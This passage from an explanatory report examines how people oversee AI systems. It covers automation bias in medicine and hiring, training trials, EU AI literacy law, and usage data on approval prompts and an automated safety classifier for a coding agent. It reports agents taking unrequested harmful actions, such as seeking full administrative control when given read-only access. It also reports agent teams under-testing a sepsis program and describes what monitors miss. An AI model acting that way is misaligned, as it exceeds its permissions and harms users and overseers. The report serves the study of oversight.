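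These experiments don't show that AI advice makes doctors worse overall. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI-supported reading or with the usual two human readers. According to Sánchez, the AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with 44% less reading work, while the others found 5.0. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common in the AI group. The trial measures the net effect of a system that is usually right. That net benefit can hide what happens when the system is wrong, which the planted-error experiments measure, so an organisation needs both figures.

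### Overseeing biased recommendations

A biased recommendation is harder to catch than a misread scan, because each recommendation may look reasonable on its own and the bias appears only across many cases. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. Some were advised by a system designed to be fair, others by a discriminatory one. Participants followed both systems equally often, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Using the fair system instead of the discriminatory one reduced gender bias in the decisions, but not bias by nationality. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is insufficient and may even perpetuate discrimination.

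*BiasLab* (2026), a study of bias in language models, describes another hiring experiment with an even stronger effect. According to its summary, people chose the candidates favoured by a race-biased AI up to 90% of the time. Without AI, they chose evenly across racial groups.

Evidence from a recruiting platform is more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares shortlists on a gender fairness score (higher is fairer). The AI's own recommendations scored at most 0.699. Shortlists that recruiters picked from those recommendations scored 0.791, so the recruiters' choices removed some of the bias. Shortlists from recruiters who ignored the recommendations and searched by hand scored 0.813. Scores were highest when recruiters looked at the recommendations first and then searched by hand.

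These findings conflict less than they seem to. The recruiters improved on what the AI offered them, but at that stage their shortlists were still less fair than those of colleagues working without it. They could also go on to look for other candidates, unlike people who can only accept or reject advice.

### Whether people and AI do better together

Results vary so much by task that it helps to average across many experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. It measured effects in Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23).

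The effect of combining people with AI depended largely on which was better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed them (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One of the pooled experiments found both effects. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. A person made the final decision in nearly all the experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. This would explain the pattern but has not been tested.

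Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update on generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). They again found that AI helped people (g = 0.53) but that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experimenters had tested the AI alone. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although no controlled comparison has confirmed this association. AI agents searched for papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

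The results in both analyses vary widely around the averages. Both analyses measure performance on whole tasks, including speed and quality, so the average could be good even if people miss many rare but serious errors.

### Making one checker responsible for the whole

The danger that checkers relax because a colleague is checking too may also arise in teams made up only of AI agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had agents write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 a patient. The two goals were incompatible, so the agents had to choose between them. In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents.

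With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with the next two models and five points or less with the two weakest. The transcripts suggest that this happened because agents in teams, having finished their own parts, tested the complete program on real data less often than an agent working alone. They also noticed the missed patients less often and were less likely to fix the problem when they did.

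Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, improved the checking. Averaged across models, teams with a lead caught a share of sepsis cases 26 percentage points higher than teams without one. The gain was 32 points when the manager also wrote a safety specification for everyone. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

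The remedy was less reliable on another task, in which the agents built a news recommender and had to limit misinformation. A safety lead alone made no clear difference (1.5 points), though a lead and a specification together gained 8.5 points. All the models came from Anthropic, and another Claude model judged the transcripts. Srinivasan and colleagues took the idea of diffused responsibility from research on human bystanders, but their experiment cannot show that human teams would respond the same way. The experiment does give an insurer a reason to ask who, if anyone, is responsible for preventing wrong refusals from reaching policyholders, separately from who signs each claim.

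### Should automated checks replace human review?

In the Claude Code results, software stopped 89% of dangerous commands and people stopped 14%, so it seems pointless to keep asking people. Suppose the insurer had an automated check that caught 89% of its 200 wrong decisions a week, leaving 22. If reviewers then read the remaining claims and caught 5% of those errors, as the testers did with commands that the classifier missed, they would find about one error a week in nearly 500 hours of reading.

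Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those under the classifier. This comparison is weaker than an experiment because Anthropic did not assign users to the two modes at random and a model did the grading. The pooled experiments also suggest that people often worsen the results of an AI that performs better than they do. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked on difficult written cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

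This is a strong case against asking people to approve routine commands one by one, but a much weaker case against human review in general. Anthropic compared its classifier with human review in some of the worst conditions for people, who had to catch a single error among dozens of prompts in a project they did not care about. The silent-defect experiment gives the opposite result, since people fixed 28 of 71 defects, all of which had passed the automated checks. Dissanayake and colleagues chose defects that the checks would miss, much as Anthropic chose commands that were clearly dangerous, so which kind of checker looks better depends heavily on which errors the experimenter plants.

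To plant an error, the experimenter must also know the right answer in advance. In real work the right answer may depend on something that only the user knows. In the experiments by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the agent was asked to compare ticket prices at the Seattle Aquarium, which has separate prices for Washington state residents. The agent consistently assumed that the user was not a resident, but for a children's museum in the same city it assumed that the user was. Users also changed their minds about what they wanted as the work went on. An automated check cannot compare an action with a preference that nobody has written down. It can compare an action with an instruction, and Anthropic's classifier did this well when an agent tried to take full administrative control after being asked for read-only access to billing data.

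Accountability is a separate reason for keeping people involved, regardless of how many errors they catch. A data-protection paper, TechDispatch (2025), argues that systems should not be left to take uncontrolled decisions affecting people's fundamental rights, partly because those affected may not know that a machine decided. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, explains that the EU's AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias. However accurate the software is, a policyholder who disputes a refusal needs someone who can explain the decision and has the authority to change it.

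But accountability does not justify keeping a reviewer who cannot do the job. If the person who signs the refusals catches almost none of the errors, the signature mainly determines who takes the blame. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, warns that compulsory oversight can give false assurance when reviewers cannot check the output. Dissanayake and colleagues make a similar point about programmers who remain formally responsible for code they do not understand well enough to judge.

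Novel errors are the hardest part of the dispute to test, since researchers cannot plant an error that nobody has thought of. The classifier's 89% applies to dangers that its makers could recognise, and might fall sharply for others. The testers' 6 catches out of 116 offer little support for the assumption, often made by defenders of human review, that people would do better with unfamiliar errors. Adding another automated check may not solve the problem either. Vaccaro and colleagues warn, about their own automated pipeline, that models from different families may still make similar errors.

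The experiments fit best with a division of work in which software checks routine actions and people spend the hours saved on the few decisions where context or consequences matter most. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems, and its classifier returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. None of the experiments measured how well people check in these cases. Errors are presumably more common in them, which should make errors easier to notice, but these are also the cases that the software could not resolve.

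## User training: what trials and surveys show

If software settles the routine cases and people review the rest, the reviewers need to be able to recognise a wrong output. Organisations usually try to teach this with a course on what AI systems can do, how to phrase a request and how to judge the answer. Such a course can make people better at using a system without making them better at catching its errors, and most evaluations would not show whether it had done both. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* that the evidence for educators' AI courses rests largely on self-reports, knowledge tests and interviews.

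### Three trials with trained doctors

Some of the most careful evidence comes from Pakistan, where Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues ran three randomised trials on medical diagnosis. Doctors worked through up to six written cases, and graders scored their reasoning as a percentage. Every doctor in the three trials had already taken an AI course, which limits what the results can show about training.

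*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial that 58 of 60 doctors completed. Those who could consult ChatGPT-4o averaged 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources averaged 42.6%, a difference of 27.5 points after statistical adjustment. The trial's registration by Akhtar (2025), *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*, specifies at least ten hours of training for every participant, so the difference reflects the benefit of access to the model among trained doctors, not the benefit of the training. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so even trained doctors failed to take full advantage of its answers.

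In *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, the abstract of a talk, Qazi nevertheless credits the 27.5 points to "a structured AI literacy intervention". The earlier trial in which GPT-4 alone outscored the doctors who could consult it provides little evidence for this. Those doctors had apparently taken no AI course, and according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, access to the model raised their scores by only two points, a difference that chance could explain. But they already scored 74% without it, so they had much less to gain than the doctors in Pakistan, and the two trials used different models.

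*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested for this bias directly in 44 doctors with 20 hours of AI training, who could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those who received sound advice. The adjusted gap was 14.0 points overall and 18.3 points for the leading diagnosis alone.

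The effect of a false recommendation on a doctor who reads it is larger than the 14-point gap between the groups. Both groups had sound advice in three cases, so if the planted errors affected only the other three, the gap in those was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the errors did not affect doctors who didn't consult it, the loss among those who did was closer to 40 points in the cases with false advice.

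The comparison group in this trial had ChatGPT's advice without the planted errors, according to both the paper and the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, *Trust or Verify?* (2025). The 14-point difference therefore combines the harm of misleading advice with the loss of useful advice, and the trial cannot separate them. In the same talk abstract, Qazi instead describes the comparison group as "unassisted physicians". If that were right, the result would mean that partly false advice is worse than none.

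*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, posted June 2026) reports a trial of a possible remedy. The researchers gave 72 trained doctors recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. Each rating was based on the averaged output of three language models from different families. The doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher.

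| Question | Trained doctors | Comparison group | Other group | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does access to a model help? | 58 | No model | ChatGPT-4o | +27.5 (22.8 to 32.2) |
| Does false advice mislead? | 44 | Sound advice | False advice in half the cases | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Do accuracy cues help? | 72 | False advice in half the cases | Same advice with cues | +7.6 (1.4 to 13.9) |

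The cues had to do more than make doctors suspicious, because half the recommendations were sound and a doctor who distrusted them all would have lost points on those cases. The 7.6-point gain is net of any such loss. However, the errors may have been easier to flag because the researchers planted them in ChatGPT's recommendations, so the other three models had no particular reason to share them. In ordinary use, several models may make the same mistake, and the doctor would then see a reassuring colour beside a wrong diagnosis.

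None of the three trials had an untrained group, so they show that automation bias persists after 20 hours of training, but not how much the training reduces it. To measure that, researchers would need to give sound advice to some doctors and false advice to others, in both a trained and an untrained group. If false advice lowered scores by 25 points among untrained doctors and 14 points among trained ones, the training would have prevented a loss of 11 points. If it lowered scores by 14 points in both groups, the training would have had no effect on automation bias, even if it had taught the doctors a great deal about AI.

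### Other courses, and practice with errors

Other medical studies also lack an untrained comparison group. *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners* reports that general practitioners and internists did better on test cases when they used AI after a tailored course than they had with neither. Since the course and the AI were introduced together, the AI alone could explain the improvement. The researchers acknowledge this, but they left out an untrained group because they expected people to lose interest in repeating long tests without a course as an incentive. A waiting list might have solved the problem by letting the comparison group take the course after the tests.

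Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on AI's capabilities and limits. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy rose for 65 students and fell for 26. Both groups gave the AI higher ratings for influence than students whose accuracy stayed the same did. Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not reliably distinguish helpful influence from harmful. The ratings are weak evidence for this, because a student can correctly report that the AI changed their mind without judging whether the change was an improvement. The lecture's effect is also unknown, because all the students attended it.

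*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), a study from outside medicine, did have a control group. Participants who learned about language models through a role-playing exercise then scored 55.2 overall on an AI literacy questionnaire, against 51.4 for the control group. The largest gains were in data literacy (5.51 against 4.41) and programming AI (4.85 against 4.10). On recognising persuasion by AI, which is closer to what a reviewer must do, they scored 5.53 against 5.42, a difference that could easily be chance. An organisation that looked only at the overall score would overestimate how much the exercise improved this skill.

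Xiao and colleagues taught 87 university educators to recognise AI's limits and evaluate its output, and had them build and test chatbots that they could then deploy in their own work. The educators produced 214 chatbots, and the researchers analysed more than 17,000 messages that the educators, their peers and end users exchanged with the chatbots over a year and a half. They found a mismatch between the educators' tests and the behaviour of the people who later used the chatbots. The programmers who missed silent defects had similar difficulty choosing a useful check.

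These results suggest that training should give users practice in choosing a check, as well as explain why checking matters. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of AI in sepsis care, recommends simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice. It also recommends that clinicians assess the patient themselves before they look at the AI's answer. Both proposals are sensible, but the review does not test them.

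The first proposal has some support from the programmers' improvement between rounds and from the visual-search experiments with frequent targets and feedback, but neither line of research measured performance months later. The case for refresher sessions rests mainly on Bainbridge's argument that skills fade without use, which would apply strongly to a reviewer who rarely sees an error.

Professional experience also offers some protection. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, incorrect AI feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. The radiographers had learned to read images, which gave them an independent basis for rejecting the AI's answer that a short course on how AI works cannot provide. The insurer's new reviewers may likewise benefit more from learning what its policies cover than from learning how a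 language model predicts words.

### How many users have had training

The available surveys show more clearly how many people use AI than how many have learned to check it. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (Velasco, Pal and Schneider, 2026), a policy brief from the European think tank interface, brings several of them together. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of EU enterprises with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. Among large enterprises, the share was 55%. A European Commission survey found that nearly a quarter of European workers use AI for work tasks.

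These figures do not show that workers use AI without approval, even though the share of workers who use it is higher than the share of enterprises that do. Large enterprises employ many more people each and are much more likely to use AI, so a quarter of workers could be using it, all with permission. To measure unapproved use, a survey would have to ask workers which tools they use and whether their employer allows them. Some would hesitate to answer honestly, especially if their employer ran the survey.

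The figures on training mostly describe plans. In the World Economic Forum's 2025 survey of employers, 77% planned to retrain staff or improve their skills to work alongside AI. Employers may not carry out these plans, and the survey did not ask workers what they had learned. The British government plans to train 10 million workers by 2030 through partnerships with Google, Microsoft, IBM and others. People who finish its short online courses earn a digital badge that is supposed to signal their competence to employers. The badges make completions easy to count but do not measure how well people spot errors at work.

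Surveys sponsored by companies that sell AI should be interpreted with particular care. In 2026, Microsoft surveyed more than 20,000 knowledge workers in ten markets, all of whom already used AI, and 58% said they now produced work they could not have produced without it. Velasco and colleagues cite this as a sign of how far adoption has gone. It is also a reason to ask how well users check AI output, since people may find it hard to judge work they could not have done themselves.

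Even with a well-designed survey, it would be hard to measure how much wrong output gets past users. People can say whether they usually check answers but can't report errors they never noticed, so self-reports could make checking look more effective than it is.

### The EU's AI literacy duty

According to Velasco and colleagues, the EU is the only region with binding AI literacy duties for organisations. Article 4 of the AI Act has applied to providers and deployers since February 2025, whatever their size or sector. The duty covers their staff and others, such as contractors, who operate or use AI systems on their behalf. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms.

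The AI literacy duty has weakened since it began. The original text required organisations to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy", according to a comparison in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). On 27 July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this with a duty to take "measures to support the development of AI literacy". Under the new text, organisations need not guarantee any specific level of literacy for any individual. Lawmakers explained that strict obligations did not suit every kind of organisation and placed an extra burden on smaller firms especially.

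*Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent website, exaggerates the difference when it calls this a change from a duty of result to a duty of effort, because the old text's "to their best extent" already described an effort. The old text did set a standard, a "sufficient" level of literacy, with which an authority could in principle compare an organisation's staff, but nobody had defined that level. The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers written before the amendment, said employers did not have to measure their employees' knowledge.

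Germany's Federal Network Agency has published guidance on the amended duty. Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, as the guidance is called, advises organisations to:

- give staff a general understanding of AI;
- consider whether the organisation is a provider or a deployer;
- consider the risks of each system in the setting where staff use it;
- keep the measures up to date as the technology changes.

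Compliance does not require a standard course, an external certificate or an AI officer. But the agency recommends recording what each measure covered, how long it lasted and who took part, as well as regular evaluation and refresher training. In its earlier answers, the Commission said that employees who use ChatGPT to write advertisements should learn about specific risks such as hallucination, and that asking staff to read a system's instructions may not be enough.

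The insurer could probably comply by teaching its reviewers about the claims system and its known errors, recording who attended and updating the session when the system changes. It would comply whether its reviewers' catch rate then rose to 80% or stayed at 15%. The catch rate could still matter if something went wrong, because the agency warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if it leads to harm. The Commission also expected penalties to be more likely where there was proof that poor training had caused an incident. The attendance record would help show that the insurer had held a course, but not that the course had prepared anyone for the error that caused the harm.

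A stricter rule covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Under Article 26, deployers must ensure that the people who work with such a system have enough training to handle and oversee it. Velasco and colleagues point out that the amendment left this obligation intact. However, it postponed the high-risk rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, the general duty to support literacy applies, which sets no required level of literacy.

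### Attending a course and catching an error

Velasco and colleagues found no published evidence that any AI literacy programme, public or private, does what Article 4 requires. They suggest that this is partly because companies teach staff to use AI productively, while the law is about how systems fail and cause harm. Buyers also have little basis for choosing between courses, since sellers don't have to show that anyone learned anything. Most of the tests that could measure learning were designed for students and the general public. They advise against certificates for now, because a certificate without a valid test would reward attendance.

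Velasco and colleagues propose a different level of training for each kind of work instead of certificates. Everyone would learn the basics, people who use a system in their job would learn how it fails and how to verify its output, and overseers of high-risk systems would learn when to intervene. Only the overseers would need a documented assessment of competence, at least once a year or when the system changes. The other two groups would need training records and a written explanation of why the training suits the role. The assessment would therefore leave out many of the people best placed to catch an error, including users like the lawyer who filed invented citations, since no one had assigned him to oversee ChatGPT.

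An organisation can test its own course without waiting for a validated national test. Suppose the insurer has a dozen reviewers. It trains six, chosen at random, while the other six wait a month for the same course. During that month it plants 300 wrong decisions among the claims, half for each group, and corrects any the reviewers miss before they take effect. If the untrained reviewers catch 60% and the trained ones 75%, the test has about an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, assuming that each catch is independent of the others. Reading the planted claims takes 15 staff hours at the usual three minutes each.

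The assumption of independence is the weak point, because one unusually careful reviewer in a group of six could account for much of the difference. The insurer should also measure each reviewer's catch rate before the course and compare the changes. It should count how many sound claims each group flags as well, since a course that only makes reviewers more suspicious will raise both the catch rate and the number of false alarms. A second test six months later would show whether the skill had faded and the reviewers needed a refresher.

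## How people oversee AI in daily work

A reviewer who does well in a test may check very little on an ordinary day, when cases are waiting and a manager is counting how many get finished. Usage records, surveys and interviews are better evidence of daily practice than experiments are. But researchers who use them don't know how many errors there were to catch, because they didn't plant the errors as they would in an experiment.

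### What an approval rate leaves out

One of the largest records of daily oversight comes from Claude Code, the programming agent in the experiment where testers approved most of the dangerous commands. Anthropic reports that in real use, people approve 97% of the agent's requests to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve requests by reflex. That may well be true, but the rate alone cannot prove it, because most requests are harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, five of them dangerous. A careful user refuses all five, plus 25 harmless ones because another approach would be better. A careless user refuses 30 harmless requests and approves all five dangerous ones. Both users have an approval rate of 97%.

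A check can approve nearly every action and still catch most of the dangerous ones. The classifier that Anthropic built to replace the prompts approves an even larger share of harmless actions than people do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an early version blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own staff. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went dangerously beyond what the user had asked for.

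The rejected plans are better evidence that users pay attention to some requests. They don't show that users are 13 times as attentive to plans as to commands, because a plan involves many choices that a user might reasonably want to change, while a command to list the files in a folder involves almost none.

The 97% also covers only the requests that users still see. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that exempts some shell commands from approval. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow every program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can also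 delete files. Anthropic does not make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule, so the share of active users with such broad exceptions could be anything from about a quarter to nearly half.

Experienced users rely less on approval prompts. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each step, generally called human-in-the-loop oversight, to watching and stepping in, called human-on-the-loop oversight.

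That is plausible, but someone who has switched off the prompts can stop an action only by interrupting, so interruptions could rise even if attention fell. Many interruptions also have little to do with danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns but pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts, usually by asking for a correction once the agent had finished. These users were clearly paying attention, but a correction at that stage comes too late to prevent damage such as a deleted database.

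### Comparing sessions that went wrong

Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions comes closer to measuring harm. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those under the classifier. "Serious" meant a rating of at least 7 out of 10, the level of deleting rows from a company's live database. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

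The classifier was still optional during these sessions, so the people using it, or their employers, had chosen it. They may have been more concerned about safety than other users, which would make the classifier look better than it is, or they may have been experienced users with long, difficult tasks, which would make it look worse. Experienced users and people with difficult tasks do seem to supervise AI less closely. Among businesses that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with only 67% on complex ones.

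Some of the harmful commands in the manual group may also have run without anyone seeing a prompt. Under manual approval, a user's broad exceptions let commands skip the prompt, but Claude Code does not apply those exceptions when the classifier is on. If the manual sessions included users with such exceptions, the comparison may partly be between the classifier and no check at all.

Both percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report how often its safety systems flagged sessions of each kind. Suppose they flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 classifier sessions. The published percentages would then mean 63 harmful sessions under manual approval and 72 under the classifier, so the classifier would have the higher rate of harm. No evidence shows that flagging rates differed this much, but the comparison depends on them. Anthropic could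 have avoided most of these problems by turning the classifier on for a random half of new users and counting harm across all new users' sessions.

### How developers divide their attention

Records of clicks do not reveal what people were trying to check. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, asked 17 experienced developers how they supervise coding agents. The researchers, all at Microsoft, found four kinds of oversight work:

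- Control in advance: developers write standing instructions for the agent or list actions it must never take.
- Planning together: they draft a plan with the agent and break the task into small pieces.
- Watching live: they follow the agent's log and stop it if it goes wrong.
- Review afterwards: they read the changed code, run tests and ask for corrections.

The developers talked most about reviewing agents' work afterwards and rarely watched it live. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this is because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. Some developers put a lot of work into the instructions, while others kept the default settings. How thoroughly they oversaw agents also depended on what was at stake. One developer approved every line of code meant for a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

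Reviewing the agent's code afterwards was tiring because the developers had not written it and had to reread it after each correction. To save effort, they treated a good plan as evidence that the agent had followed it, took passed tests as proof that the code was right, skimmed summaries for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One developer had shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier.

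Checking the plan may explain some of the 39% rejection rate in Claude Code. It is a sensible way to steer an agent, but it does not help when the agent departs from the plan, which one of the developers said sometimes happens. Relying on tests is also risky because silent defects can pass them, especially if the agent writes both the code and the tests and misunderstands the task the same way in each. One developer gained confidence when two different agents gave similar answers, but this is reassuring only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

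Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, and nearly all used agents several times a week. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when agents did shorter tasks than they do now. The interviews show that these practices exist, but not how common they are. The division into four kinds also partly reflects the interviewers' questions, which covered what people did before, during and after the agent's work.

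A later survey suggests that developers who carefully review an agent's code are about as likely as others to approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, questioned 203 developers about seven types of action, such as reading secret files and running destructive commands. Overall, 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Reviewing code is not enough to catch harmful actions, because an agent can leak a password while writing good code.

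Developers who knew about the risks did not seem to review agents' actions more carefully. Among those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more. Developers on safety-critical systems also reported less careful approval than others for six of the seven types of action.

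The survey relied on volunteers' accounts of their own habits, and the researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions as incomplete, rushed or otherwise suspect. Still, people have little reason to exaggerate their carelessness. Developers who inspected a line-by-line comparison of the code before and after the agent's changes tended to pay closer attention to several sensitive types of action. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited what agents did, so most would have had trouble reconstructing an action they had approved too quickly.

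### Agents in production

Companies can also limit how much an agent does before a person has to intervene. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed people who build agents and analysed 86 systems in use or in pilot trials. Of the 60 respondents who answered the question about steps, 68% said their agent took at most 10 before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. The researchers also interviewed 20 teams, 16 of which had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance instead of letting the agent plan freely.

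A step limit sets how often people can check an agent's work, but it does not ensure that they do. It can even make checking worse by making approval fatigue more likely. An agent that needs 100 steps for a task and stops after every five, for example, interrupts someone 20 times. It would be better for the agent to stop just before an action that is hard to undo, however many steps it has taken.

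According to the paper's abstract, 74% of the systems "depend primarily on human evaluation". That figure comes from just 31 respondents. They could choose several methods, so it shows that people checked the output but not that they were the main safeguard. About half (52%) also used a language model as a judge. In some of the companies interviewed, cases in which the model had low confidence went to experts, who also checked a random sample of the rest. Without the random sample, nobody would discover errors the model was confident about.

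Human evaluation can also be slow to reveal mistakes. One team, whose agent was built to help clinicians get insurance approval for treatment, learned of errors only through later consequences, such as financial losses or delays for patients. Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their professional networks and at events for agent builders, and collected their data between April and November 2025. They warn against treating the percentages as fixed. Agents were already working for longer by the end of that period. The longest uninterrupted turns in Claude Code (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

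### Caseworkers who can overrule a score

Public employment offices have been using automated recommendations for much longer. In 2014, Poland introduced a system that used 24 pieces of information to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could apply for. Clerks could reject the result, but early statistics indicated that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

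The clerks mostly lacked time to consider each case in detail and feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. The low override rate was therefore poor evidence that staff were satisfied with the results. After criticism from auditors and a ruling by the Constitutional Court, the government decided to abolish the system by December 2019.

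Caseworkers in Sweden had more room to use their judgement, but this did not improve results on average. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, studied 130,705 decisions that 892 caseworkers made in 2022. An algorithm predicted whether a jobseeker would soon find work, and recommended either searching alone or joining a support programme. The caseworker then met the jobseeker remotely and decided. Because the booking system assigned caseworkers roughly at random, Rambjer could compare the results of their choices with what would have happened if everyone had followed the algorithm.

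Among jobseekers left to search alone, the share who found work was 1.3 percentage points lower when caseworkers chose them than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen. This suggests that caseworkers were worse at reserving the programmes for those who needed them most. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm by this measure. Caseworkers who departed from its recommendations more often also had lower overall employment among their jobseekers. The algorithm itself was only modestly accurate, classifying 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification.

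Rambjer doubts that caseworkers' poor predictions explain the whole result. When caseworkers rejected a programme because they thought the jobseekers would find work anyway, those jobseekers found work more often than a random selection would have. Caseworkers may have been pursuing other aims, such as respecting a jobseeker's wishes. The algorithm had also recommended too few programme places for Swedish-born jobseekers. Caseworkers gave them more, but employment in that group fell.

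The records from Poland and Sweden show that an organisation cannot judge oversight by its override rate alone and also needs to know whether the overrides were right. Poland's rate was low partly because refusing was difficult, and in Sweden more frequent overrides were associated with worse outcomes.

### What a reviewer needs in order to refuse

In Poland, working conditions hindered oversight more than limited attention did. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish system, argues that research on oversight has focused on why people rely too much on machines and has neglected the conditions they work in. It finds that policy, organisation, professional practice and technology all affect whether front-line staff can supervise an algorithm.

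Time is the easiest condition to calculate. Three minutes per claim may be enough for the insurer's reviewers to check a payment against the policy's expiry date, but not to read a long medical file. Reviewers who don't have time to read the file can only guess or approve the claim, and better training would not change this.

Reviewers also need to see the information behind a system's recommendation. Swedish caseworkers saw the recommendation but not the score that produced it. For recently unemployed people, the cutoff was 0.2, so the system would have recommended a programme to jobseekers scoring 0.19 and 0.02 alike, although only the first was a borderline case. Showing the score would have helped caseworkers decide where to spend their time.

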